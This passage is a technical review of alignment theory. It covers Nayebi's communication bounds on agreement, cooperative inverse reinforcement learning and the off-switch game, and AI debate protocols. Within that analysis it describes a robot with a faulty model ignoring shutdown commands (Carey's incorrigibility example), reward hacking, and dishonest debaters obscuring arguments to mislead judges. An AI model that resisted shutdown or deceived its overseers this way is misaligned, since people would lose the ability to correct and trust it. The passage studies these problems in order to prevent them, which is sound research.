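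The second stage of the upper bound's proof relies on Aaronson's theorem, so the probability in that stage has to come from the common prior that the agents constructed in the first stage. That prior need not be one that any of them started with, and it may give no weight to the states that matter. In the modified four-state dialogue, for example, a feasibility check that permits probabilities of zero would accept the prior that put all its weight on state 3. Under that prior, the agents agree with probability 1, although they still disagree in states 1 and 2.

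Someone deploying an AI system would presumably want a different probability, the frequency with which people and the system agree in situations that actually arise. A probability calculated from the agents' own priors or from a constructed prior guarantees nothing about that frequency unless that prior is realistic.

### The lower bounds

Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange. The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times".

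| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All protocols | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) |
| Protocols that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than they started | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) |
| Protocols that build a common prior from messages of limited force | Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) |

No number of bits is enough for agreement in the two-state test, so that case satisfies any lower bound, but it doesn't show how many bits are needed when agreement is possible. Proving that requires a case that is hard but solvable.

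The scaled-sum task from the first section meets this condition. With two agents, each knows her own number exactly but can use only an average for the other's. Their expectations will usually differ by more than ε unless each has narrowed the other's number to a range about ε wide. There are about 1/ε such ranges, and naming one takes log(1/ε) bits. For ε = 0.1, that is a little over three bits.

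The factor M follows if the numbers for different objectives are unrelated, since the agents then have to repeat the exchange for each objective. The factor N² corresponds to the number of pairs of agents and is too large for the sum. The agents can form a line and pass a running total along it, each adding her own number, and then pass the final total back. With suitable rounding, this takes about 2N messages of log(4N/ε) bits each and leaves every agent's expectation within ε/8 of the true value. For 100 agents and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,400 bits, whereas N² log(1/ε) is about 33,000, and the ratio grows with N. A bound that grows with N² therefore requires a harder objective than the sum. This does not affect the dependence on M, from which Nayebi draws his main conclusion.

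The second lower bound applies to what he calls smooth protocols, in which the agents' beliefs at the end are less than half as far apart as their priors were. The additional ν reflects the communication needed to bring the beliefs together, but it makes little difference to the bound. The proposition takes ν to be at most 1 and ε to be below ν/2, so log(1/ε) is always more than 1 bit. Adding ν can therefore at most double the bound, and Ω notation ignores constant factors.

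Only the third bound grows with the number of states. It assumes a limit on how much a message can reveal. A message of b bits may be at most β^b times as likely in one state as in another, for some fixed β above 1. With β = 3, a single bit can at most triple the odds between two states. Nayebi considers this realistic, since agents usually change their minds gradually. He also requires the protocol to reach a common prior by satisfying Hellman and Samet's condition on chains of states. With D states joined in chains, about D probability ratios have to be consistent, which accounts for the factor D. If ν = 1, the 20 facts in the earlier example require on the order of a million bits under this bound, compared with about three bits under the general bound.

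Nayebi describes this bound and the upper bound as closely matched for this class of protocols because D appears in both. The match is doubtful because the assumption of tight partitions guarantees a common prior from the start. To interpret one another's announcements, the agents must know what each of them would announce in every state, and agents who know one another's posteriors in full can calculate the common prior without exchanging a message. Aaronson's procedure then takes a number of messages that does not depend on D, provided that the probability 1 − δ is also measured under the calculated prior. The term Dν therefore seems to reflect the communication needed to construct a prior in a particular way, and agents may be able to agree without it.

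Nayebi concludes from the lower bounds that trying to encode all human values is intractable, which he calls "No-Free-Lunch" in alignment. He recommends finding a small set of values on which people can agree. How strongly the bounds support this depends on how many separate objectives human values amount to. For two agents and ε = 0.1, the general bound is about three bits per objective, ignoring constants. Five objectives need about 17 bits, and a million need about 400 kilobytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when M is exponentially large, for example when there are as many objectives as states and each state takes hundreds of facts to describe. Even then, the objectives must be largely unrelated, because the agents do not have to exchange new bits for each one if what a person wants in one situation is a good guide to what she wants in others.

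### Agents with limited computing power

The bounds so far cover the number of messages but not the time agents take to compose them. To include that time, Nayebi gives each agent the two tools from Aaronson's version, adapted for agents without a common prior. An agent can calculate f_j for any state and can draw random states from any other agent's prior. Both operations take people longer than AI systems, so the total time depends on how many of the N agents are people. That dependence is only linear, so replacing people with faster AI systems does little to offset the exponential growth described next.

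The second tool is a strong assumption, because an AI system that can sample from a person's prior already has a working model of what that person believes. Nayebi compares this to a limited theory of mind. Finding out what people believe and want is a large part of the problem that alignment protocols are supposed to solve.

The agents build trees of samples and add noise to their messages, as in Aaronson's procedure. Nayebi needs a noise distribution that tapers off gradually, having found that uniform noise is not good enough for the proof. If each sample branches into B further samples, a conversation of T messages takes roughly B^T samples, so the upper bound on messages becomes an exponent. The time for the first stage grows as B to the power N²D, and the time for the second as B to the power 9M²N⁷/(εδ)², where δ is now the share of the failure probability reserved for that stage.

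In the example with 20 facts and ε = 0.1, B must be at least 400. Even without the constants, the first stage then needs 400 to the power of about four million, a number with more than ten million digits.

Nayebi gives an example with less demanding settings: two agents, one objective, a common prior and ε = δ = 1/2. He also requires the agents to imitate perfect Bayesians to the standard Aaronson proposed, with a tolerance of 1/2. The bound on the number of tool uses has about 19 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. Aaronson's figure for two agents with ε = δ = 1/2 is just as unusable, but has about 11,000 digits. Much of the difference probably arises because Nayebi's formula is designed for any number of agents and objectives.

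These upper bounds show that this method is impractical, but they leave open whether another could work. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for protocols that use sampling trees, which shows that some of the computation is unavoidable for them. In the proof, two agents have priors that differ only by a small amount ν, concentrated on a rare state. A random draw finds that state with probability about ν, so noticing the difference takes on the order of 1/ν draws. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, the number of draws grows exponentially, reaching about 485 million for 20 states and ν = e⁻²⁰.

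Nayebi concludes from this result that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective by doing something its designers did not want, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples. The proof shows only that sampling will miss some rare states. It does not model an AI system that searches for those states and exploits them. Missing them also does not prevent (ε, δ)-agreement with a fixed tolerance. If δ is 0.1, the agents may disagree completely in a state with a probability of one in 485 million and still meet the criterion.

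The definition accounts for rare dangers only if someone singles them out. Nayebi therefore advises deliberately searching for the situations that matter most for safety and giving each group of them its own ε and δ. For instance, if one objective covers only requests that could lead to serious harm, its δ applies within that group, however rare such requests are. This approach requires someone to be able to identify the dangerous situations in advance.

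### Why study ideal agents?

Real people and AI systems are not perfect Bayesians, and they do not always report their beliefs honestly. Nayebi argues that this makes the lower bounds more worrying, because if agreement is hard for rational, honest agents with unlimited computing power, it can only be harder for agents that are less rational, communicate less well or have something to hide. In a May 2025 talk, he drew a practical principle from this, that people should avoid whatever is already inefficient in the ideal case. A LessWrong post on the framework, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, gives another reason for wanting lower bounds, which is that no one really knows how hard alignment is.

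The argument works for lower bounds that cover every protocol, as long as the real task is as hard as the one in the proof. It does not work for the upper bounds, because real agents may not be able to agree within the number of messages that is enough for ideal agents.

It also assumes that irrationality always makes agreement harder, and the two-state test is a counterexample. Perfect Bayesians who start at 0.9 and 0.1 stay there. Two ordinary people might settle on 0.5, or one might defer to the other, ending the dispute after one exchange. That would not meet Nayebi's criterion, which calculates each agent's expectation from that agent's original prior, but it would be enough for many practical purposes.

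Pretraining raises a different doubt about how much the lower bounds matter. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to follow a particular person's wishes. If that writing already contains most of what the model needs to know about human values, the model gets most of the bits in the lower bound from pretraining, and people need to supply only a few through ratings or conversation.

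Pretraining is consistent with the theorems, which count only the bits agents exchange once they have their priors, not the resources used to form them. Pretraining can make the priors more alike, which reduces ν. In the two-state test, the agents lack similar priors and cannot get them by talking. But people disagree with one another, so a model whose prior resembles the average of their writing will still differ from many of the individuals it deals with.

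Pretraining also cannot help in the hard case behind the general lower bound, where each agent's number is independent of everything the others could have learned beforehand and therefore has to be communicated. Some human preferences are like this, such as one that someone formed this morning and has told no one about. Much of what people want can be learned in pretraining, however, because they have often written about it. For example, most people want their assistants to be honest and to keep their passwords private. The lower bounds limit what pretraining can achieve only to the extent that human values consist of many facts that cannot be learned beforehand, and the proofs do not establish how many there are.

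## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an agreement problem

CIRL resembles Aumann's setting more closely than debate or amplification does. A person and a robot start with the same prior. The person then learns something that the robot does not, and the robot infers what it can from her behaviour. They also share a reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. The main difference from Aumann's setting is that the person can convey her knowledge only through her actions.

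### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by the following parts:

- a set of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants and stays fixed throughout the game
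- a reward function, which gives a number for every combination of state, actions and θ
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The first state and θ are drawn at random, and only the person sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The robot may base its choices on all past states and actions, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

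The reward measures what is good for the person, even when the robot receives it. If the robot notices that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some rather than start wanting coffee for itself. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone perform a task and infers which reward she is maximising, assuming she acts as if she were alone. In CIRL she knows that the robot is learning from her, so she may do better by making coffee slowly and showing the robot where the spare beans are.

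### One planner instead of two players

As noted in the first section, a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for one actor. That actor is an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. In each round, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The person knows θ and takes the action the rule names for it. The coordinator knows the rule, so it can use the person's action to update its probabilities for θ.

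The coordinator's problem is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one actor planning without seeing the whole state, which here includes the hidden θ. Any pair of strategies in the game corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected reward. The players can therefore play optimally with strategies that depend only on the current world state and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

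With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from for the person alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through them. Because the person knows θ and everything the robot knows, a planner can find her best action for each θ separately, which here means considering only 30 combinations of action and θ. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational, and in the larger games it can solve, the person still teaches the robot.

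The reduction assumes that both players follow the coordinator's plan. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can program a person to do so, and a real person and robot would have to arrive at compatible strategies on their own.

### Paperclips and staples

The main example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is a game about making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

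The robot can't learn any more about θ, so it should act as if θ were its average under the robot's current beliefs. Making 50 paperclips and 50 staples is worth 50 whatever θ is, while making 90 paperclips is worth 90θ. The robot should therefore make only paperclips if the average of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each item is worth only 1. A robot that expects such literal demonstrations learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the same robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, the only value at which a literal demonstrator would not prefer two of one item. It then makes 50 of each.

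The person should teach in this way whenever doing so raises the total value of what the two players make. If she makes two paperclips, they end up with 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. If she makes one of each, their goods are worth 51. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554), where the lower limit follows by symmetry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same limits for the optimal equilibrium.

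| How the robot learns about θ | Value of the person's items at θ = 0.52 | Value of the robot's items at θ = 0.52 | Total at θ = 0.52 | Average total over all θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstration | 1.04 | 46.8 | 47.84 | 69.00 |
| Informative demonstration | 1.00 | 50 | 51.00 | 69.27 |
| The person states θ | 1.04 | 50 | 51.04 | 69.28 |

The game's rules do not allow the last option, which is included for comparison. Teaching adds little to the average because a literal demonstration already leads the robot to the right choice for most values of θ.

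Literal demonstrations can also leave a robot unsure of a perfectly rational person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for any action that is best under two different goals. Suppose an action is the single best choice under goal A but one of two equally good best choices under goal B. A robot that starts with a probability of 1/2 for each goal and sees this action can raise its probability for A only to 2/3.

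Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. The demonstrator steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward from a random starting point. In one example, the literal demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations. An algorithm produced all the demonstrations, so the experiment supports the claim that teaching helps the robot, but not that people would teach this way. In a further test, the robot did best when it modelled the demonstrator as roughly rather than perfectly rational, because under perfect rationality too many reward functions predict the same path.

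### Translating the game

In a remark in the framework's first version, Nayebi (2025) translates CIRL into agreement between two agents about one objective. The objective f is the reward, the messages are the agents' expected rewards, and the common prior is the distribution over the first state and θ. Each state in his translation consists of a world state and both players' actions.

This list of states leaves out θ, which has to be included because the reward depends on it. Once it is added, the person's partition separates the values of θ and the robot's does not, since in CIRL only the person knows θ. The framework also requires a finite number of states, so θ would have to be limited to values such as whole hundredths.

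Actions are harder to fit into an agreement problem. A prior over states that include actions assigns each action a probability, but the players choose their actions, partly in response to what they learn. One remedy is to treat the value of each robot option as a separate objective. Divided by 90, the three objectives in the office-supplies game are θ for paperclips, 1 − θ for staples and 5/9 for 50 of each. In a longer game, every plan would need its own objective, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

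With these repairs, agreement limits the loss from letting the robot choose. The person knows θ, so her expectation for each option is its true value. If the robot's expectations are all within ε of hers, the option it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because it can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. For ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8 in the game's original units.

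### Stating θ instead of demonstrating it

The translation works less well for the messages the parties may send. In the framework, the person announces her expectation for paperclips, which is 0.52. That number is θ, so the robot learns θ from one message. She can then make two paperclips, since she no longer has to teach the robot, and the robot makes 50 of each. A two-bit message would be enough, because she only has to name the best of the robot's three options.

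The total rises by only 0.04, but the translation has removed the conflict between earning reward and conveying information, and that conflict is why CIRL differs from inverse reinforcement learning. The translation has also assumed away the original difficulty, which is that the person cannot write down her utility function correctly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper, explicitly assumes that she cannot. If she could, the robot would not need to learn the function from her behaviour.

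Alternatively, the translation could treat the person's actions as her messages. This keeps the restriction on communication, but makes agreement too strict a test of success. The robot sees one of three actions, so it can form at most three estimates of θ. It would need at least 45 to be within 0.01 of θ with probability 0.9, because each estimate covers a range only 0.02 wide. The players therefore cannot reach (0.01, 0.1)-agreement about the value of paperclips, although they can play the game optimally. For example, if θ is 0.95, the person makes two paperclips and the robot's estimate is only 0.78, but it correctly makes 90 more.

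Agreement on every option is sufficient but not necessary for a good choice, so a lower bound on the communication needed to reach agreement is not a lower bound on the communication needed to play a CIRL game well. The framework's upper bounds do not apply to the game either, because they count announcements of expectations, which the game does not allow.

The agents in the framework receive no rewards, and Nayebi assumes that they report honestly. In CIRL, the person has a reason to be honest, because misleading the robot reduces her own reward. Leaving out the shared reward may therefore do little harm to the robot's beliefs. But without it, there is no way to calculate how much reward the person should give up to teach the robot.

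Both formalisms assume that the listener knows how to interpret what the speaker does. Nayebi makes all partitions common knowledge, and in CIRL's optimal solution the robot knows what the person would do for every θ. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) examines what happens when this assumption fails. He studies a robot that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs. Each time, the person suggests an option, but she is also still learning which is best. The two can learn as fast as possible if she uses her suggestions only to encode what she has seen. But if the robot decodes them differently, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

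Nayebi presents his framework as more general than CIRL because it does not assume a common prior and allows for several objectives, more agents and rich histories. The first three differences are real, but the last is doubtful. He says CIRL makes a "Markovian assumption" that may limit the use of history, but CIRL's players may use strategies that depend on everything they have observed. They can provably do equally well using only the current state and the robot's beliefs, which already summarise what the history reveals about θ.

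### Agreeing on the best action

Nayebi's alternative to agreement on full expectations, described earlier, is to let f mark the best action. In the office-supplies game, each of the robot's three options would have its own f, marking whether that option is best.

This works better here than it did for the traveller, because the person knows which option is best. When she teaches optimally and makes two paperclips, the robot learns that θ is above 51/92. Making ninety paperclips is best when θ is above 5/9, which is only slightly higher, so the robot is 99.7% sure that this is the best choice. The players disagree only when θ falls between those two values or in the matching gap below 0.5, which together have a probability of about 0.24%. They therefore reach (0.003, 0.003)-agreement with a single action. After a literal demonstration, the robot chooses the wrong option with a probability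 of 1/9, so they fail to agree even for δ = 0.1, and the definition therefore distinguishes optimal teaching from literal demonstration.

But checking whether the players agree on the robot's best option ignores what the person loses by teaching. Suppose she could make 200 of one item or 100 of each. At θ = 0.52, making 100 of each to teach the robot would lower the value of her own output by 4 and raise the value of the robot's by only 3.2. She should make 200 paperclips and let the robot make the wrong choice, for a total of 150.8 instead of 150. The agreement test counts this optimal play as a failure. If f marked the best pair of strategies instead, this play would count as a success, but someone would have to solve the CIRL game before they could calculate f.

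### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the CIRL template to ask whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, and only she knows U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because a rational person stops the action when it would be harmful, so her decision reveals the sign of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

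A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting, so any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason not to wait. An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes. If the person in this example makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 8 − 12p, which is better than acting at once when p is below 1/3. The paper models errors more realistically, with serious mistakes less likely than trivial ones. It also gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

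The agreement framework has no equivalent of the robot's decision whether to disable its off switch. Disabling the switch means refusing to receive a message, but the framework's agents listen to one another in every round. Whether the robot has a reason to listen depends on its rewards, which the translation into agreement leaves out.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The argument for deference relies on the robot having a sound model of what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a faulty model can lead the robot to ignore the person's instructions. In the example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% probability that the programmers make a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the value of the risky action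 as 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and however much it learns about θ.

The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the person's expected reward by 2.5. Her reward in the other cases is at most 2, so her expected reward is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it will do more good by ignoring it. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the command, she can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. This also fails if the robot can find a way to avoid the states in which the command works.

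Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose that in the off-switch example the robot gives U = −20 a probability of zero, although it is possible. The robot is then certain that the action is worth 10, sees no benefit in waiting, and would interpret any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. The earlier theorems do not cover this robot because they assume that it has the correct posterior. Hadfield-Menell's later thesis reports a related result: if a robot follows orders but its model omits something the person cares about, it continues to take suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

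Nayebi's framework does not require a common prior, which helps with some of these errors. One message corrects the robot if it gives the true U a small positive probability, the person can announce U, and the robot trusts her. But if the robot gives the true U a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it. The framework does not cover sign errors, because all its agents share the same f. Carey's person and robot could both be certain that θ is 1 and still value the same action at −50 and 54.

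Carey concludes that safe shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than a whole prior and reward function, such as one small verified module. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also stops relying on uncertainty about the reward to produce deference. He instead gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and only then doing its task. He proves that the agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game in which the players do not see everything. A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* objected that an agent maximising expected values in strict order will in practice consider only its first goal unless it can predict the relevant outcomes with certainty.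 Nayebi replied that the four safety goals are tests of single steps and do not depend on long-range predictions, but someone still has to specify those tests correctly.

### Learning when to defer

*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions and replaces the robot's fixed prior over preferences with learning from experience. In each round, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer around the system chooses whether to let it act alone or to ask the human, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees in the same round. This restriction is meant to isolate the AI's incentive to ask.

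The main theorem applies when the game has a *potential*, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. If the AI gains by acting alone more often, the potential rises. The human's expected reward is the potential plus a term that depends on the AI's strategy, and that term could fall. The theorem therefore also assumes, roughly, that asking is a burden. Under that assumption, any increase in autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human.

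In a simulated grid containing lava, the AI learned to ask the human near the lava, and the simulated human learned to oversee it there. Together they eliminated safety violations, even though the simulated human knew nothing about the task and only picked random moves that avoided the lava. In a second test, also without real people, one 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and another played the human on tasks that involved using software tools. The models learned to concentrate oversight on the risky decisions.

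The players in these experiments never have to report or match their expectations of reward. They succeed by coordinating on when to ask and when to oversee, so treating the protocol as a form of agreement would mean adding an exchange of beliefs that it does not need. The guarantee depends instead on the designer setting the costs and penalties correctly, which leaves it vulnerable to the kind of error Carey describes.

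## Debate as an agreement problem

Unlike CIRL, debate is meant for AI systems that might mislead people if doing so benefited them, and it relies on a rival to expose the deception. The person has no reward at stake and only judges who has won.

### The debate game

In the simplest version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, each debater first states an answer to the question, and both may give the same one. They then exchange statements, and the judge reads the whole exchange before picking a winner. The game is meant for training, and afterwards a developer can ask a debater for its answer without running the rest of the debate.

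The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments and replies, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters play as well as possible, one path is enough, because each has chosen their strongest argument at every turn. Similarly, a novice who cannot judge the moves of two Go experts can still learn from the final score of one game which of them is probably better. A debater who abandons a line of argument therefore concedes. In the holiday example, if Alice proposes Alaska, Bob replies with Bali and Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Alice has abandoned her own answer.

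### From a million steps to one

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. A snapshot is everything in the computer's memory after a given step. They agree on the snapshot at the start, but Alice's snapshot for the end is wrong. She must also give a snapshot for the halfway point, and Bob then says which half contains an error. He needs a half that begins with a correct snapshot and ends with a wrong one, which is the second half if Alice's halfway snapshot is correct and the first half if it is wrong. They repeat this on the half he picks.

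If Alice's snapshots are wrong from step 700,000 onwards, the debate goes as follows.

| Halving | Alice gives a snapshot for step | Her snapshot is | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | correct | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | wrong | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | correct | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | correct | 699,999 to 700,000 |

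After 20 halvings, Alice and Bob agree about the snapshot for step 699,999 and disagree about the one for step 700,000. The judge carries out step 700,000 and sees who is right.

The same method settles disputes about counting. There are 82,025 prime numbers below 2²⁰. If Alice says there are 82,026, her count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong. Repeatedly halving the part she counted wrong leads to a single number that the judge can test.

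Halving also explains why debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. A memory of S bits has 2^S possible states, so a computation that uses S bits must either stop within about 2^S steps or repeat itself forever. Halving reduces 2^S steps to one in S rounds. For a problem in PSPACE, S grows only polynomially with the size of the question, so the length of the debate does too, even though the computation may be exponentially long.

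Irving and colleagues prove the theorem from a textbook fact about PSPACE. Any yes-or-no question in this class can be rewritten as a statement of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that…", which ends in a condition that is quick to check. Alice chooses the moves, Bob chooses the replies and the judge checks the condition. Alice can force a win if the statement is true, and Bob can if it is false. A judge who hears only a single unopposed argument can settle only problems in NP, where every "yes" has a short proof.

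Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from it that, in theory, the judge's own ability need not limit the difficulty of the questions that debate can settle.

### When debaters cannot run the whole computation

Bob can pick the right half only if he knows the correct snapshot at each midpoint, which he generally learns by running the computation himself. A computer can easily run a million steps, but the theorem also covers computations of 2³⁰⁰ steps, which no machine could finish. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

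In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop this assumption for the honest debater. In their protocols, the honest debater wins with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, or about 21 million if T is 2²⁰, ignoring constant factors.

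The theory also covers steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. It treats the person as a black box that answers yes or no. The debaters predict these answers from what they learned in training, and only the judge asks a real person. The number of questions the judge asks does not grow with the length of the computation, so in principle a rater could check a contract of any length by reading a fixed number of sentences.

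That fixed number can be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* sets out a version of the protocol in which Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step, because people do not always give the same answer to the same question. She and Bob then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and this number and Alice's probability determine the answer for that step. Bob can object at any point. The judge then estimates the disputed probability by asking the same question many times, and Bob wins if Alice's figure is off by more than a set margin. The margin depends on a number K, which measures how strongly errors in the individual probabilities can affect the final answer. For K = 1 the margin is 1/600, and the formula for the number of samples gives roughly 20 million. If the disputed step is a human judgement, each sample is another answer from a person.

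A more basic limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that a person could check from beginning to end. For a large program, this would mean documentation that explains every part and answers every plausible objection in advance. Debates that break a claim into smaller ones avoid this requirement, because the debaters spell out only the part in dispute, but they have a different weakness.

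### Obfuscated arguments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how people could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know one exists.

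Suppose Alice says that a program works because each of its 1,000 functions works. One function has a bug, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can only pick a function at random, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing her. The judge can't treat Bob's failure as evidence that the program works, because Bob would nearly always fail even when there is a bug. The judge also can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest Alice whose functions all work would make the same argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscation arose naturally in the earlier experiments, so it may be a common outcome in some debates rather than a rare trick.

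In their own protocol, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability. Alice must pick a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. In the example, Bob can give each function a 0.999 chance of working. Alice does not know where the bug is, so she cannot show that any of these numbers is wrong. Yet together they are consistent with the program always failing, because exactly one function could always be faulty. Bob can therefore reject her conclusion without finding the bug.

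Bob can use the same reply to defeat an honest Alice whose functions all work. Each of his probabilities is then too low by only 0.001, an error too small for her to demonstrate. To win, she needs a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't affect the conclusion. The first section's example about published papers is more stable. If two thirds of the papers support an assumption, Bob must lower his probabilities for those papers by at least 1/4 on average to cast doubt on the majority, and Alice has a much better chance of demonstrating an error that large. For a program, she might provide overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them doesn't undermine her case.

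An honest prover wins against any estimator if she can find a stable argument and solve the subclaims. If only unstable arguments exist, she loses even when she is right. An honest estimator needs no such condition, and wins on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses. His strategy comes from repeatedly playing the prover against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first. The guarantee therefore takes the form of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first.

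The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given others. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Li and colleagues show that this kind of stability is equivalent to a low value of the sensitivity ρ described in the first section, and use the equivalence to build a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument. He therefore does not need to know which subclaim is false or anything about Alice's strategy, so honesty is a dominant strategy for him as well as for her.

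At each level of the debate, a false claim leads to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, if Alice's original claim is false, she loses a single debate with probability at least 1/64. If she has to win 300 such debates in a row, she succeeds less than 1% of the time. With 99 subclaims for every claim, checking everything would take almost a million judgements.

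The saving disappears for arguments that depend on every detail. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one error among the 50 would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a sensitivity of 1,000. Grouping the steps into ten chapters of ten sections of ten steps lowers ρ to 10 at each of the three levels, but the product across levels is still 1,000.

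| Protocol | What an honest debater must be able to do | What the judge does | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Run any computation, however long | One quick check | Every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out an argument that a person could check in full | A fixed number of human judgements | Every question |
| Prover-estimator debate | Prover: find a stable argument and solve its subclaims. Estimator: match the prover's computation | A human judgement on the last subclaim | Average over questions |
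| Li and colleagues' protocol | Prover: find an argument with low ρ and solve its subclaims. Opponent: calculate the odds | One human judgement per debate, over about ρ^d log n debates for a question of n bits | Every question |

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The objection to equal ability does not apply to doubly-efficient debate, where the dishonest side may be far more powerful. It applies more to prover-estimator debate, whose estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. The guarantees do all assume that one side plays honestly. Whether training produces an honest side depends on whether it finds the strategies that the theorems show to be best.

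### Two provers who must agree

In the first version of his framework, Nayebi translates debate into agreement between two provers who must agree exactly, so ε and δ are both zero. A test of whether their expectations have converged replaces the verifier. The natural objective f is 1 if the disputed answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

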